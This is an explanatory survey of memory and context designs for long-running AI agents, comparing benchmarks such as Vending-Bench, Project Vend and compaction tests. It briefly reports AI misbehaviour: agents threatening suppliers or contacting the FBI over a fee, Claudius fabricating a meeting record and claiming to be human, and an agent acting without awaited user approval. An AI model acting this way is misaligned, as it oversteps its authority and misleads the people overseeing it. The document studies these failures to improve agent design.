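Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, used a simpler design in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which simulates a vending machine. The model saw the last 30,000 tokens of its history. Older messages were dropped without a summary, so no summarizer could add false statements, but the agent lost anything it had not written in its notes.

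The agent could keep notes in a scratchpad, a store of named values and a database that it could search by meaning, none of which had a size limit. Unlike the Village's memory file, these notes were visible to the agent only when it used a tool to read them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which earned the most on average, wrote a long summary of every day's business and never reread one. Backlund and Petersson suggest that the writing may still have helped it reason. The one human who tried the task used the scratchpad for suppliers' e-mail addresses and account numbers, which are hard to reconstruct.

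Most failed runs began when the agent assumed, on the morning of an order's expected delivery date, that the goods had arrived. They often came later in the day, so the attempt to restock failed. The agent could have waited for the delivery e-mail. Instead, one agent tried to close the business and report the daily fee to the FBI, and another spent weeks threatening its supplier with legal action. By then the agent's own complaints presumably made up much of the history it could see. One run with Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after the agent reread an old delivery e-mail and noticed its date.

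#### Does a larger window help?

Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with larger windows did worse. Use of the note-taking tools didn't differ significantly between settings, so the smaller windows did not lead agents to keep better notes. This is one of the few comparisons that changed only the memory, but it had five runs per setting, results varied widely between runs, and the model was weak even for early 2025.

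Backlund and Petersson then asked whether agents failed because the context window filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's window filled after 51 simulated days on average, and its sales stopped after 102. Across nine models, the two dates were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.17). The researchers conclude that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns.

The agents' input stopped growing when the window was full, and in seven of the nine models, sales stopped after that, when early messages had started to drop out. This is evidence against the idea that agents failed because their input kept growing, but lost history could have contributed to some failures. The misread delivery dates show that an agent can also fail without forgetting anything.

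#### The successors

*Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and adds delayed deliveries and dishonest suppliers. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a second-hand description, the harness trims the history at 69,000 tokens and provides tools for notes and reminders. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports each model's average over five runs.

In mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led this test, followed by GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, according to Petersson's talk *Vending-Bench* (2026). The newer Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7, which Petersson links to Anthropic's removal of a training component meant to develop business skills. Training can evidently change the result a great deal even when the memory tools stay the same.

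Andon Labs also gave agents real businesses to run, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Fortune (2026) reports that each has a lead agent, with sub-agents for purchasing, customers and logistics. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) describes orders for 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, and deliveries of too much bread on some days and none on others. Petersson thinks the agent probably forgot old orders because they had dropped out of its context window.

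That is an omission. The harness could show the agent a list of recent orders whenever it is about to place another, which would fix the problem more directly than asking for better notes.

### Project Vend: from notes to business records

Anthropic and Andon Labs made a similar change in a shop at Anthropic's office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop under the name Claudius and kept notes on balances and expected cash flow. Anthropic names learning and memory as substantial challenges. For example, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days.

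Claudius also recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place, on 1 April 2025, after claiming to be a human in a blue blazer. According to its notes, the team said someone had modified Claudius to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius then returned to normal work. The invented meeting apparently helped end its belief that it was human, so an agent's recovery doesn't show that its records are correct.

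Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which new tools reduced how much its agent, Claudius, had to remember. Claudius received a database of customers, suppliers and orders, and could set itself reminders. The inventory system always showed what each item had cost, so Claudius no longer had to remember this when setting a price. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a product request, and counts this among the most effective changes. The company compares such procedures to an institution's memory because they help staff avoid mistakes that others have already made.

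Weeks with a loss became rare, but the memory design wasn't the only reason, since Anthropic also moved to newer models and changed the instructions. A database also doesn't verify what people tell the agent. One employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for its new manager.

### Claude Plays Pokémon: a self-kept knowledge base

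In Claude Plays Pokémon, an Anthropic employee's project, Claude plays *Pokémon Red* using screenshots and button presses. According to Summify, the original harness consisted of tools, a system prompt with basic facts about the game, the recent conversation, and a knowledge base that Claude writes as its long-term memory. *Claude Plays Pokémon* reports that the prompt included reminders for Claude to use the knowledge base and not to trust its own knowledge.

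The second reminder guards against errors that come from training, such as Gemini's search for the Tea, but it also gives the notes more authority. If Claude misreads a wall as a door and records it, it can catch the mistake only by checking the screen, which it may misread the same way.

Earlier versions of the harness had two partial safeguards against this. A second Claude regularly reviewed the player's actions to stop it from getting stuck, and the harness limited the memory files to help prevent mistakes. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* reports that both were gone by the time Claude finished the game. A stronger model may need fewer such safeguards, but it's hard to tell from this run because other parts of the harness had also changed and nobody ran the older models in the new version.

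Other Pokémon projects give the model much more help, according to *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up*, so their results are hard to compare with Claude's. Gitpedia's *Continual harness* describes one in which a second model reads part of the trajectory during the game and can edit the player's memory, instructions, skills and sub-agents. This lets the system fix bad instructions as well as bad notes, but it can also turn a mistaken lesson into an instruction.

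The quality of notes also depends on the model. Lorica describes an experiment in which an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer one kept ten and got much further. The newer model stored plans and rules it had tested, and left out what it could see without notes.

### Coding agents: memory files with compaction

Coding agents usually combine several kinds of record. The Agentic AI Foundation's overview *Agent memory* describes how Claude Code loads standing instructions written by people and, separately, Claude's own notes. It warns against mixing the two, because the agent's inferences could then gain the authority of approved rules. Memory files also tend to collect old decisions, duplicates and guesses, which make them untrustworthy even if they are still readable.

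The agent also has compaction summaries of the current session in addition to these files. Either can introduce a mistaken conclusion, and a summary that only repeats a note can make that note seem better supported.

The main products differ in who writes the notes and when:

- *Claude Code.* *Deep Dive into Claude Code Harness*, an unofficial analysis, describes a separate agent that extracts memories after Claude finishes a reply. When the harness loads memories later, it takes their age into account.
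- *Codex.* *Memory Writing Agent*, an unofficial copy of one of its prompts, asks a model to merge summaries of individual sessions into a lasting memory. The model also receives a list of what has changed. In the example, this was one new session, alongside 29 that it had already processed.
- *OpenClaw.* It keeps a dated file of notes for each day and a curated file for the long term, according to *Memory system design for long-running agent systems*. The daily files can show when a claim first appeared.

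With Anthropic's memory tool, the developer decides how and where to store the files, so they can save every version. Anthropic's *Memory and dreaming for self-learning agents* presents a process called "dreaming" as a research preview. In this process, separate agents review the transcripts of past sessions and propose changes to memory, according to ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems*.

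Revising notes from the transcripts is safer than revising them from earlier notes, because the reviewer can notice when a tool result contradicts an entry. But the reviewer can still reproduce errors.

Some evidence suggests that these tools help agents finish tasks. Anthropic's *Context management* reports that combining the memory tool with automatic clearing of old tool results improved performance on an internal search test by 39 percent. The figure doesn't show how many of the stored notes were true.

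Coding agents have another advantage that has little to do with memory. They can reopen and test the files they produce, and version control software saves earlier versions. If an agent reads in its notes that a function works, it can check this in seconds by running a test. The shop agent has no equally quick way to check a note about why sales fell.

### Rewriting the whole file or editing one line

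Every design must handle old entries, and whether it rewrites everything or changes single lines affects which errors are likely. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang et al., 2025), usually called the ACE paper, showed the danger of rewriting everything. In its example, an agent worked through tasks in AppWorld while a model rewrote the agent's collected lessons after each step.

| | Length of the lessons (tokens) | Accuracy (%) |
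|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 0 | 63.7 |
| After step 60 | 18,282 | 66.7 |
| After step 61 | 122 | 57.1 |

In a single rewrite, the model replaced the detailed lessons with a few general sentences. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. The agent then did worse than it had with no lessons.

One design stores lessons as separate numbered entries, each with a count of how often it has helped or done harm. After a task, a model proposes new entries or changes to specific existing ones, and ordinary code merges these into the file. Because no model rewrites the other entries, one bad answer can't erase them.

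This was a single case from 2025, and later models may be less likely to make such a mistake. It is also easy to catch, because a harness can compare the new file's length with the old one's and reject a sudden drop, as the Village's harness does. But that check would miss a rewrite that keeps 90 percent of the text and deletes the one line about an unpaid refund.

Small edits have since become common. Anthropic's memory tool lets Claude create, change and delete individual files, Codex is prompted to make incremental updates, and the Pokémon project above also works through individual edits. Small edits let an operator see which line changed and when.

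A weakness of stored notes is that false and outdated lines stay until somebody notices them. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which the facts changed after an agent had stored them. An agent that only added entries scored 0.21, while one without any memory scored 0.31. Using the newest entry whenever entries conflicted did no better. The test is hard on memory by design, but it shows that an agent can perform worse with accumulated notes than with none.

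The two methods can be combined. The agent edits single entries during ordinary sessions, and the harness saves a copy of the notes before any full rewrite. The operator can then compare the two versions and restore lines that should have been kept.

### What the designs have in common and where they differ

These runs used different models, tasks and tools, so comparing them can suggest why errors last but can't prove it. Even a change of model within one business is hard to interpret. The Stockholm café lost about $6,000 under Gemini 3.1 Pro and seemed to do better under GPT-5.5, but Petersson points out that Gemini had run it during the burst of publicity after the opening.

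The Village's staff added a second Claude Opus 4.5 that ran in a harness based on Claude Code, and over four months they noticed no major difference in competence between the two agents. This suggests that neither harness held the model back much more than the other did. However, this was an impression rather than a measurement, and it didn't cover the accuracy of the agents' notes.

| Design | Access to the original record | How an error tends to enter | How it spreads | What can end it |
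|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appended notes with forced rewrites (AI Village) | Through another model's answer | The agent notes its own explanation as fact | It stays in view every session and reaches others through chat | A correction, or a rewrite that drops the line |
| Short file with an archive (AI Village, since May 2026) | Good, if the agent opens the archive | The short file omits a detail or points to an old note | Slowly, if nobody reads the archive | Opening the archive or an earlier version |
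| Moving window with optional notes (Vending-Bench) | E-mails and stock, but not old messages | The agent misreads an event or forgets an order | Its recent messages repeat the claim | Rereading the e-mail or checking the stock |
| Business records (Project Vend, second phase) | Good for orders, costs and customers | Someone enters a wrong figure or an unproven claim | Every decision that uses the record repeats it | Comparing the record with the bank or the shelves |
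| Knowledge base (Claude Plays Pokémon) | The current screen | The agent misreads the game | The agent trusts the note over its own knowledge | Another look at the game, then an edit |
| Memory files with compaction (coding agents) | Usually good, through transcripts and code | A summary adds a decision, or a note generalises too far | The harness loads it in later sessions | A failed test, a human edit or an older version |

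### Which design suits which task

For an agent that runs a shop or handles accounts, a database should hold stock, orders and payments, and the harness should show the relevant figures before each decision. The agent's notes should contain only what doesn't fit in the database, such as a supplier's promise to call back. A fairly short context window is enough if the agent can look up everything else.

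For writing software, memory files with compaction work well because code and tests provide a constant check. People should write the standing instructions, and the agent should keep its own notes in a separate file. The agent doesn't need notes on anything that the code or a test can show.

When goals change over many months, small dated entries are easier to retire than a single long text. The agent should keep a short core of notes in context, along with an index of the archive. Since agents seldom open archives unprompted, the harness should search the archive at fixed points, such as when a new goal starts or an action fails twice. When a goal ends, the operator can remove the notes that applied only to it.

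An agent exploring a new game or an undocumented system needs a knowledge base it can edit often. Each entry should record what the agent saw, so that the agent can check it again. If the agent runs on a weaker model, adding a second model to review its actions may be worthwhile.

For research across many documents, the agent should have the full sources and an index to them. It can then clear old search results from its context and fetch them again when needed, which is safer than relying on a summary of them.

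An agent that does short, repeated jobs may not need a memory of its own. Lorica recommends comparing it with an identical agent that starts each task with an empty memory, and tracking accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in. If the two do equally well, the memory isn't improving results and can let errors accumulate.

An operator can compare memory designs for a long run by starting each trial from the same point. Petersson's team copies the state of a real business into a simulation and replays one moment many times. In one case, a listener had asked an AI-run radio station to play a Nazi marching song, and the team replayed the request 25 times for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90 percent of its trials, and two other models always refused. The shop's operator could instead keep the model fixed and change the memory design, starting every copy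 on the Thursday when coffee runs low.

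## How to judge whether lost detail or unverified notes do more harm

An operator with a limited budget has to choose between keeping more of the history and checking more of the notes. The better choice depends on whether lost detail or unverified notes do more damage. The shop's empty shelf doesn't show which, because both contributed to it.

### The case for each side

Those who blame lost detail can argue that a false note misleads an agent mainly when the agent has nothing to compare it with. If the shop agent could still have seen the order and the arrival message, it could have worked out that the coffee took two working days, despite its note. Keeping the history would preserve the detail and expose the false note, whereas correcting the note would fix only that note. Checking notes often requires the history too, because nobody can trace an entry to a tool result that the harness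 has discarded. The distortions that Jiang and colleagues planted did far less damage when memory still held other evidence.

Those who blame unverified notes can argue that an agent has no reason to check a false entry. An agent that lacks a delivery date can look it up, which usually means repeating some work. But if the date in its notes is false, it places the order, records the result and may write further entries based on the mistake. Keeping more text doesn't remove the false entry. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, agents given both stored rules and trajectories did worse on average than agents given only trajectories, so having records at hand did not protect them from bad rules.

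Both arguments are incomplete. Evidence helps only if the agent uses it, and the agent that sent Leslie every movie title still had the user's original wording in its context. An omission prompts a search only if the agent can tell that something is missing. An agent can't make a payment without an account number, but if it has lost a rule against making the payment, it can go ahead without noticing. Summer Yue's agent apparently lost the instruction to wait for her approval, and nothing in its context showed that there had been such a rule.

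### When an omission creates a false entry

The two problems overlap when a summary drops a caveat, for example when "Coffee may come on Tuesdays" becomes "Coffee comes on Tuesdays."

If an agent's notes record a wrong guess about a supplier as fact, a researcher could count the error as an omission or a false entry. Keeping the full history would show that the agent had guessed, and calling the supplier would show that the guess was wrong, so either remedy would work. Researchers therefore can't tell which problem matters more by counting errors of each type. They have to apply each remedy separately and measure how much the results improve.

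### An experiment that would separate them

The experiment needs four groups of runs. Agents work with the full history or without it, and with checked or unchecked entries.

1. *Save a starting point.* Copy the agent's files, accounts and log partway through a long task, so that every run starts from the same situation.
2. *Prepare the entries.* Take the agent's notes and a summary of its history. Make a second version in which a person or script has compared every entry with an outside source and corrected the false ones. The check must not add facts that were missing, because it would then repair omissions too.
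3. *Add the history to half the runs.* These agents receive the same notes and summary as the others, plus the complete history.
4. *Run all four combinations* on the same tasks, several times each, with the same tools and limits. In the checked runs, new entries go through the same check.
5. *Record* the success rate, the number of actions and any damage that the agent could not undo.

The table shows three hypothetical sets of success rates, in percent.

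| Possible result | History, checked | History, unchecked | No history, checked | No history, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost detail does more harm | 82 | 80 | 62 | 60 |
| False entries do more harm | 82 | 67 | 79 | 64 |
| The harm comes mainly from the combination | 82 | 80 | 78 | 60 |

In the first row, losing the history lowers the score by 20 points whether or not anyone checks the entries, and checking raises it by only 2. In the second row, checking raises the score by 15 points with or without the history, while losing the history lowers it by 3.

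The third row shows an interaction, which means that the effect of one remedy depends on the other. Checking gains 18 points without the history but only 2 with it, so the interaction is

(78 − 60) − (82 − 80) = 16 points

The question of which problem does more harm has no single answer here, because either remedy would prevent most of the damage. The operator could choose the cheaper one. A negative interaction would mean that checking helps more when the history is available, perhaps because the agent needs the history to use a corrected entry.

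Interactions are hard to measure precisely. With 300 independent runs in each group and success rates around 75 percent, the standard error is about 2.5 points for each group's success rate and 5 points for the interaction. An interaction of 16 points would be clear, but one of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

The full history is also an imperfect standard, because models use long texts less well than short ones and the history of a several-week run won't fit in the context window. For such runs, the researcher could give the agent a searchable log instead, but the test would then also measure whether the agent opens the log.

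### How much lost history costs

None of the nearest existing tests tries the two remedies both separately and together. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much compaction disrupts a task that an agent can otherwise do. It uses 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts: 79 web searches, 96 software problems and 25 office tasks. A quarter, half or three quarters of the way through a successful run, one of twelve models replaced the history with a summary about a tenth as long. The agent then continued from the same point and was allowed only as many actions as the successful run had needed to finish.

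Agents finished 56.7 percent of the tasks on average, and 68.5 percent with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve summarizers. The drop from 100 percent slightly overstates the loss from summarizing, because an agent that has solved a task three times can still fail on the fourth try.

The researchers also tested agents that received only the task and the environment as the earlier work had left it, without the history or a summary.

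| Point of compaction | Search, no summary (%) | Search, summary (%) | Coding, no summary (%) | Coding, summary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way | 26.9 | 52.9 | 66.7 | 64.0 |
| Halfway | 15.4 | 42.6 | 58.1 | 72.7 |
| Three quarters | 7.4 | 34.6 | 71.9 | 86.1 |

Lost detail does more harm when the environment holds no other copy of it. Late compaction hurt search most and coding least. A coding agent saves its progress in the program's files and can find it there after compaction. When the agent had edited a file before compaction, it solved 86.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 53.0 percent when it had not. A search agent's progress consists of candidates it has found or ruled out, and these exist only in its context.

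The errors in the summaries give some support to each side. A model that compared the summaries with the histories found that they omitted 25.3 percent of what the agent needed to continue and distorted 5.6 percent. More than 90 percent of the failed runs used up all their actions. In 95 percent of failed runs, the agent tried to recover lost information, and agents were more likely to repeat finished work when the summary had left out something important. This fits the view that omissions make agents repeat work. But the repeated work led to failure because actions were limited, and some of these agents would presumably have finished if they had been allowed more.

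Omissions were much more common than distortions, but unjustified certainty appeared in nearly as many failures as omissions did. Among failed runs that used up their actions, 48.8 percent had a summary with an important omission and 46.0 percent had one that presented an unverified guess as fact. Among the few that stopped early, the figures were 47.8 and 56.7 percent. Chen and colleagues give these figures only for failed runs, so we can't tell from them how much either error raises the risk of failure.

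Two of the search tasks show how much it matters whether a summary presents a finding as confirmed or tentative. In one, the agent had to identify a school with a Latin name that was founded by merging a girls' school and a boys' school. Just before compaction, it found Emmanuel College, which matched the merger but has a Hebrew name. Some summaries presented the college as the answer, and agents that received them could submit a wrong answer after only two actions. Agents reached the right answer from only two of the twelve summaries, both of which left other possibilities open.

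In the other task, all twelve summaries mentioned that a promising article had eight authors, although the question required seven. Three listed this as a reason to reject the article and one only recorded the mismatch. The agent succeeded with all four. The other eight summaries left open whether the article might still be right, and with five of these the agent used up all 39 remaining actions. Counting only the preserved facts would not have shown this difference.

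#### Dropping history without a summary

Min and Chen included a harsher test of omission, in which the harness dropped the oldest exchanges and wrote nothing in their place. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, success fell from 84.1 percent with the full history to 53.2 percent, and average steps rose from 12 to 30. Success on easy tasks hardly fell, but on hard ones it dropped from 69.8 to 18.5 percent. With ordinary summaries, overall success was 76.8 percent, so an operator worried about invented entries should not abolish summaries.

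In software work, forgetting more selectively did much less damage. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compared summarizing with hiding old tool output. Agents using Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 54.8 percent of the problems when the output was hidden and 53.8 percent with summaries. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 35.6 and 36.0 percent, but when that model reasoned before answering, hiding output did better by five percentage points.

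Hiding tool output removes detail but adds no statements, so this result could mean that the lost detail hardly mattered, or that the summaries preserved useful details but added harmful entries that cancelled out the benefit. Coding agents can usually reopen a file they need, and they can still see their own past actions when tool output is hidden. The AppWorld agents also lost the record of their actions, which may be why they needed so many more steps.

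### How much false entries cost

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the figures behind Bronsdon's warning about accumulated notes. In its main simulation, an agent had to choose the right tool for each task, and the right choice changed without notice partway through. After the change, the agent succeeded 21 percent of the time with a memory that kept every entry, 31 percent with no memory, and 95 percent with a memory that withdrew entries once enough evidence contradicted them.

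Keeping only the latest successful choice didn't help, because the agent had to succeed with a different choice to replace the old one in memory, and the old entry kept it from trying any others.

In a simplified model, Zhou and colleagues show that a memory with outdated entries is worse than none if

ξη > b

Here ξ is the chance that the harness shows the agent an outdated entry, η is the chance that the agent then follows it, and b is the benefit of the entries that are still correct. If the agent sees an outdated entry in half its tasks and follows it 60 percent of the time, success falls by 30 points. The memory is still worth having if its correct entries raise success by more than 30 points.

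A fixed program, not a language model, made the decisions in these simulations, so they measure how much damage outdated entries do if an agent follows them, but not how often a real agent would follow them. Withdrawing entries raised success by 74 points in the period after the change but by only 16.7 points over the whole run, because the old entries had been right for much of it.

A separate test did use a language model, which answered questions about facts that had changed. It got 58.3 percent right when the memory kept every version and 89.0 percent when new facts replaced old ones. This is better evidence that outdated entries mislead language models, but the researchers don't report how the model scored without memory.

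#### Do agents ignore their notes?

A false note can do little harm if the agent ignores it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, damaged the memories of four agent systems to see what the agents relied on. Removing or replacing records of past tasks clearly lowered success on most tasks. Damaging the short lessons drawn from those records usually changed little, even in a system that stored only such lessons.

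This counts against the view that false notes do more harm, but less than it seems. The researchers damaged the lessons by replacing words with obvious error codes, meaningless symbols or general remarks about art and literature. An agent can recognise such text as useless and ignore it, but a false note such as "The supplier delivers on Tuesdays" looks like any other fact. The original lessons were also often general advice, such as checking a person's exact name, which a capable model might follow anyway.

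In the same study, some believable notes did harm. The researchers examined web tasks that an agent solved without the lessons but failed with them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on map tasks, half of these failures came from jumping to a conclusion that a lesson suggested, and another 31 percent came from a wrong assumption about the page. For Qwen3-32B, most came from lessons that distracted the agent from its task. Zhao and colleagues report only percentages, so we can't tell how many tasks the lessons made the agent fail.

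### A rough division of the damage

Min and Chen's filter removes summary entries that have no source. If an agent succeeds less often with a summary than with the full history, the improvement from applying the filter gives a rough idea of how much of that loss the unsupported entries caused.

| Tasks and model | Full history (%) | Summary (%) | Filtered summary (%) | Share of the gap regained |
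|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.1 | 76.8 | 82.1 | 73% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 85.3 | 74.8 | 78.0 | 30% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.1 | 78.9 | 80.0 | 34% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 82.1 | 84.2 | 83.2 | No gap |

In the first row, compaction lowers performance by 7.3 points, and the filter recovers 5.3 of them, or 73 percent. This is weak evidence that unsupported entries cause about three quarters of the loss and lost detail the rest, because with MiniMax-M3 on the same tasks, the filter recovers less than a third. With only three runs per setting, chance alone could also move the 73 percent up or down by 15 points or more.

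Because entries with and without a source were correct about equally often, the regained share measures the harm from unsupported plans and interpretations, whether true or false. The filter keeps false entries that have a source, so the rest of the gap includes the harm from those entries as well as from lost detail. The filter also deletes some useful entries, which makes the regained share too low. These were short tasks with forced early compaction, so the split could be quite different in a run lasting weeks.

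### Which problem to tackle first

On a task that takes a few hours, lost detail probably does more harm than unverified notes, because the agent has little time to build on a false entry, and redoing work whose details were lost can use up the time it has. The operator should compact the context late, at natural breaks, and keep tool results where the agent can retrieve them.

Over several months, unverified notes probably become the bigger problem. An agent that looks up a missing fact can write it down again, but a false note can lead to more false notes, and even accurate notes can go out of date. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes mostly from simulated changes like those in *TEPA* and individual cases like Gemini 2.5 Pro's, neither of which compares the two problems over a long run.

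Unverified notes do more harm when the agent can easily recheck the facts, for example by looking at the code or the stock again. If its notes have a visible gap, the agent will look up the missing fact when it needs it. A false entry gives it no reason to look, so the harness has to force the check. Losing detail is worse for things the agent can't look up again, such as the exact words of a promise made by telephone. If the only record is gone, no later check can recover it or show that a note about it is wrong, so the harness should keep such records word for word.

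Which does more harm depends partly on whether the agent can undo its actions. A small order of coffee placed by mistake does little harm, because the shop can sell it later. Before an action that is hard to undo, such as a payment or a deletion, the operator should worry most about errors that let the agent go ahead without noticing a problem. These include false entries, such as "refund not yet sent" when the customer already has the money, and lost prohibitions, such as Yue's instruction to wait. The harness should check the fact with an outside source and enforce the prohibition itself. A missing address is less dangerous, because the agent can't send the parcel until it finds one.

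The shop runs for months, can recheck most of what it records, and can't easily take back a payment. Its operator should therefore pay for note checks before paying for longer summaries, but should keep the original text of every customer request and supplier promise.
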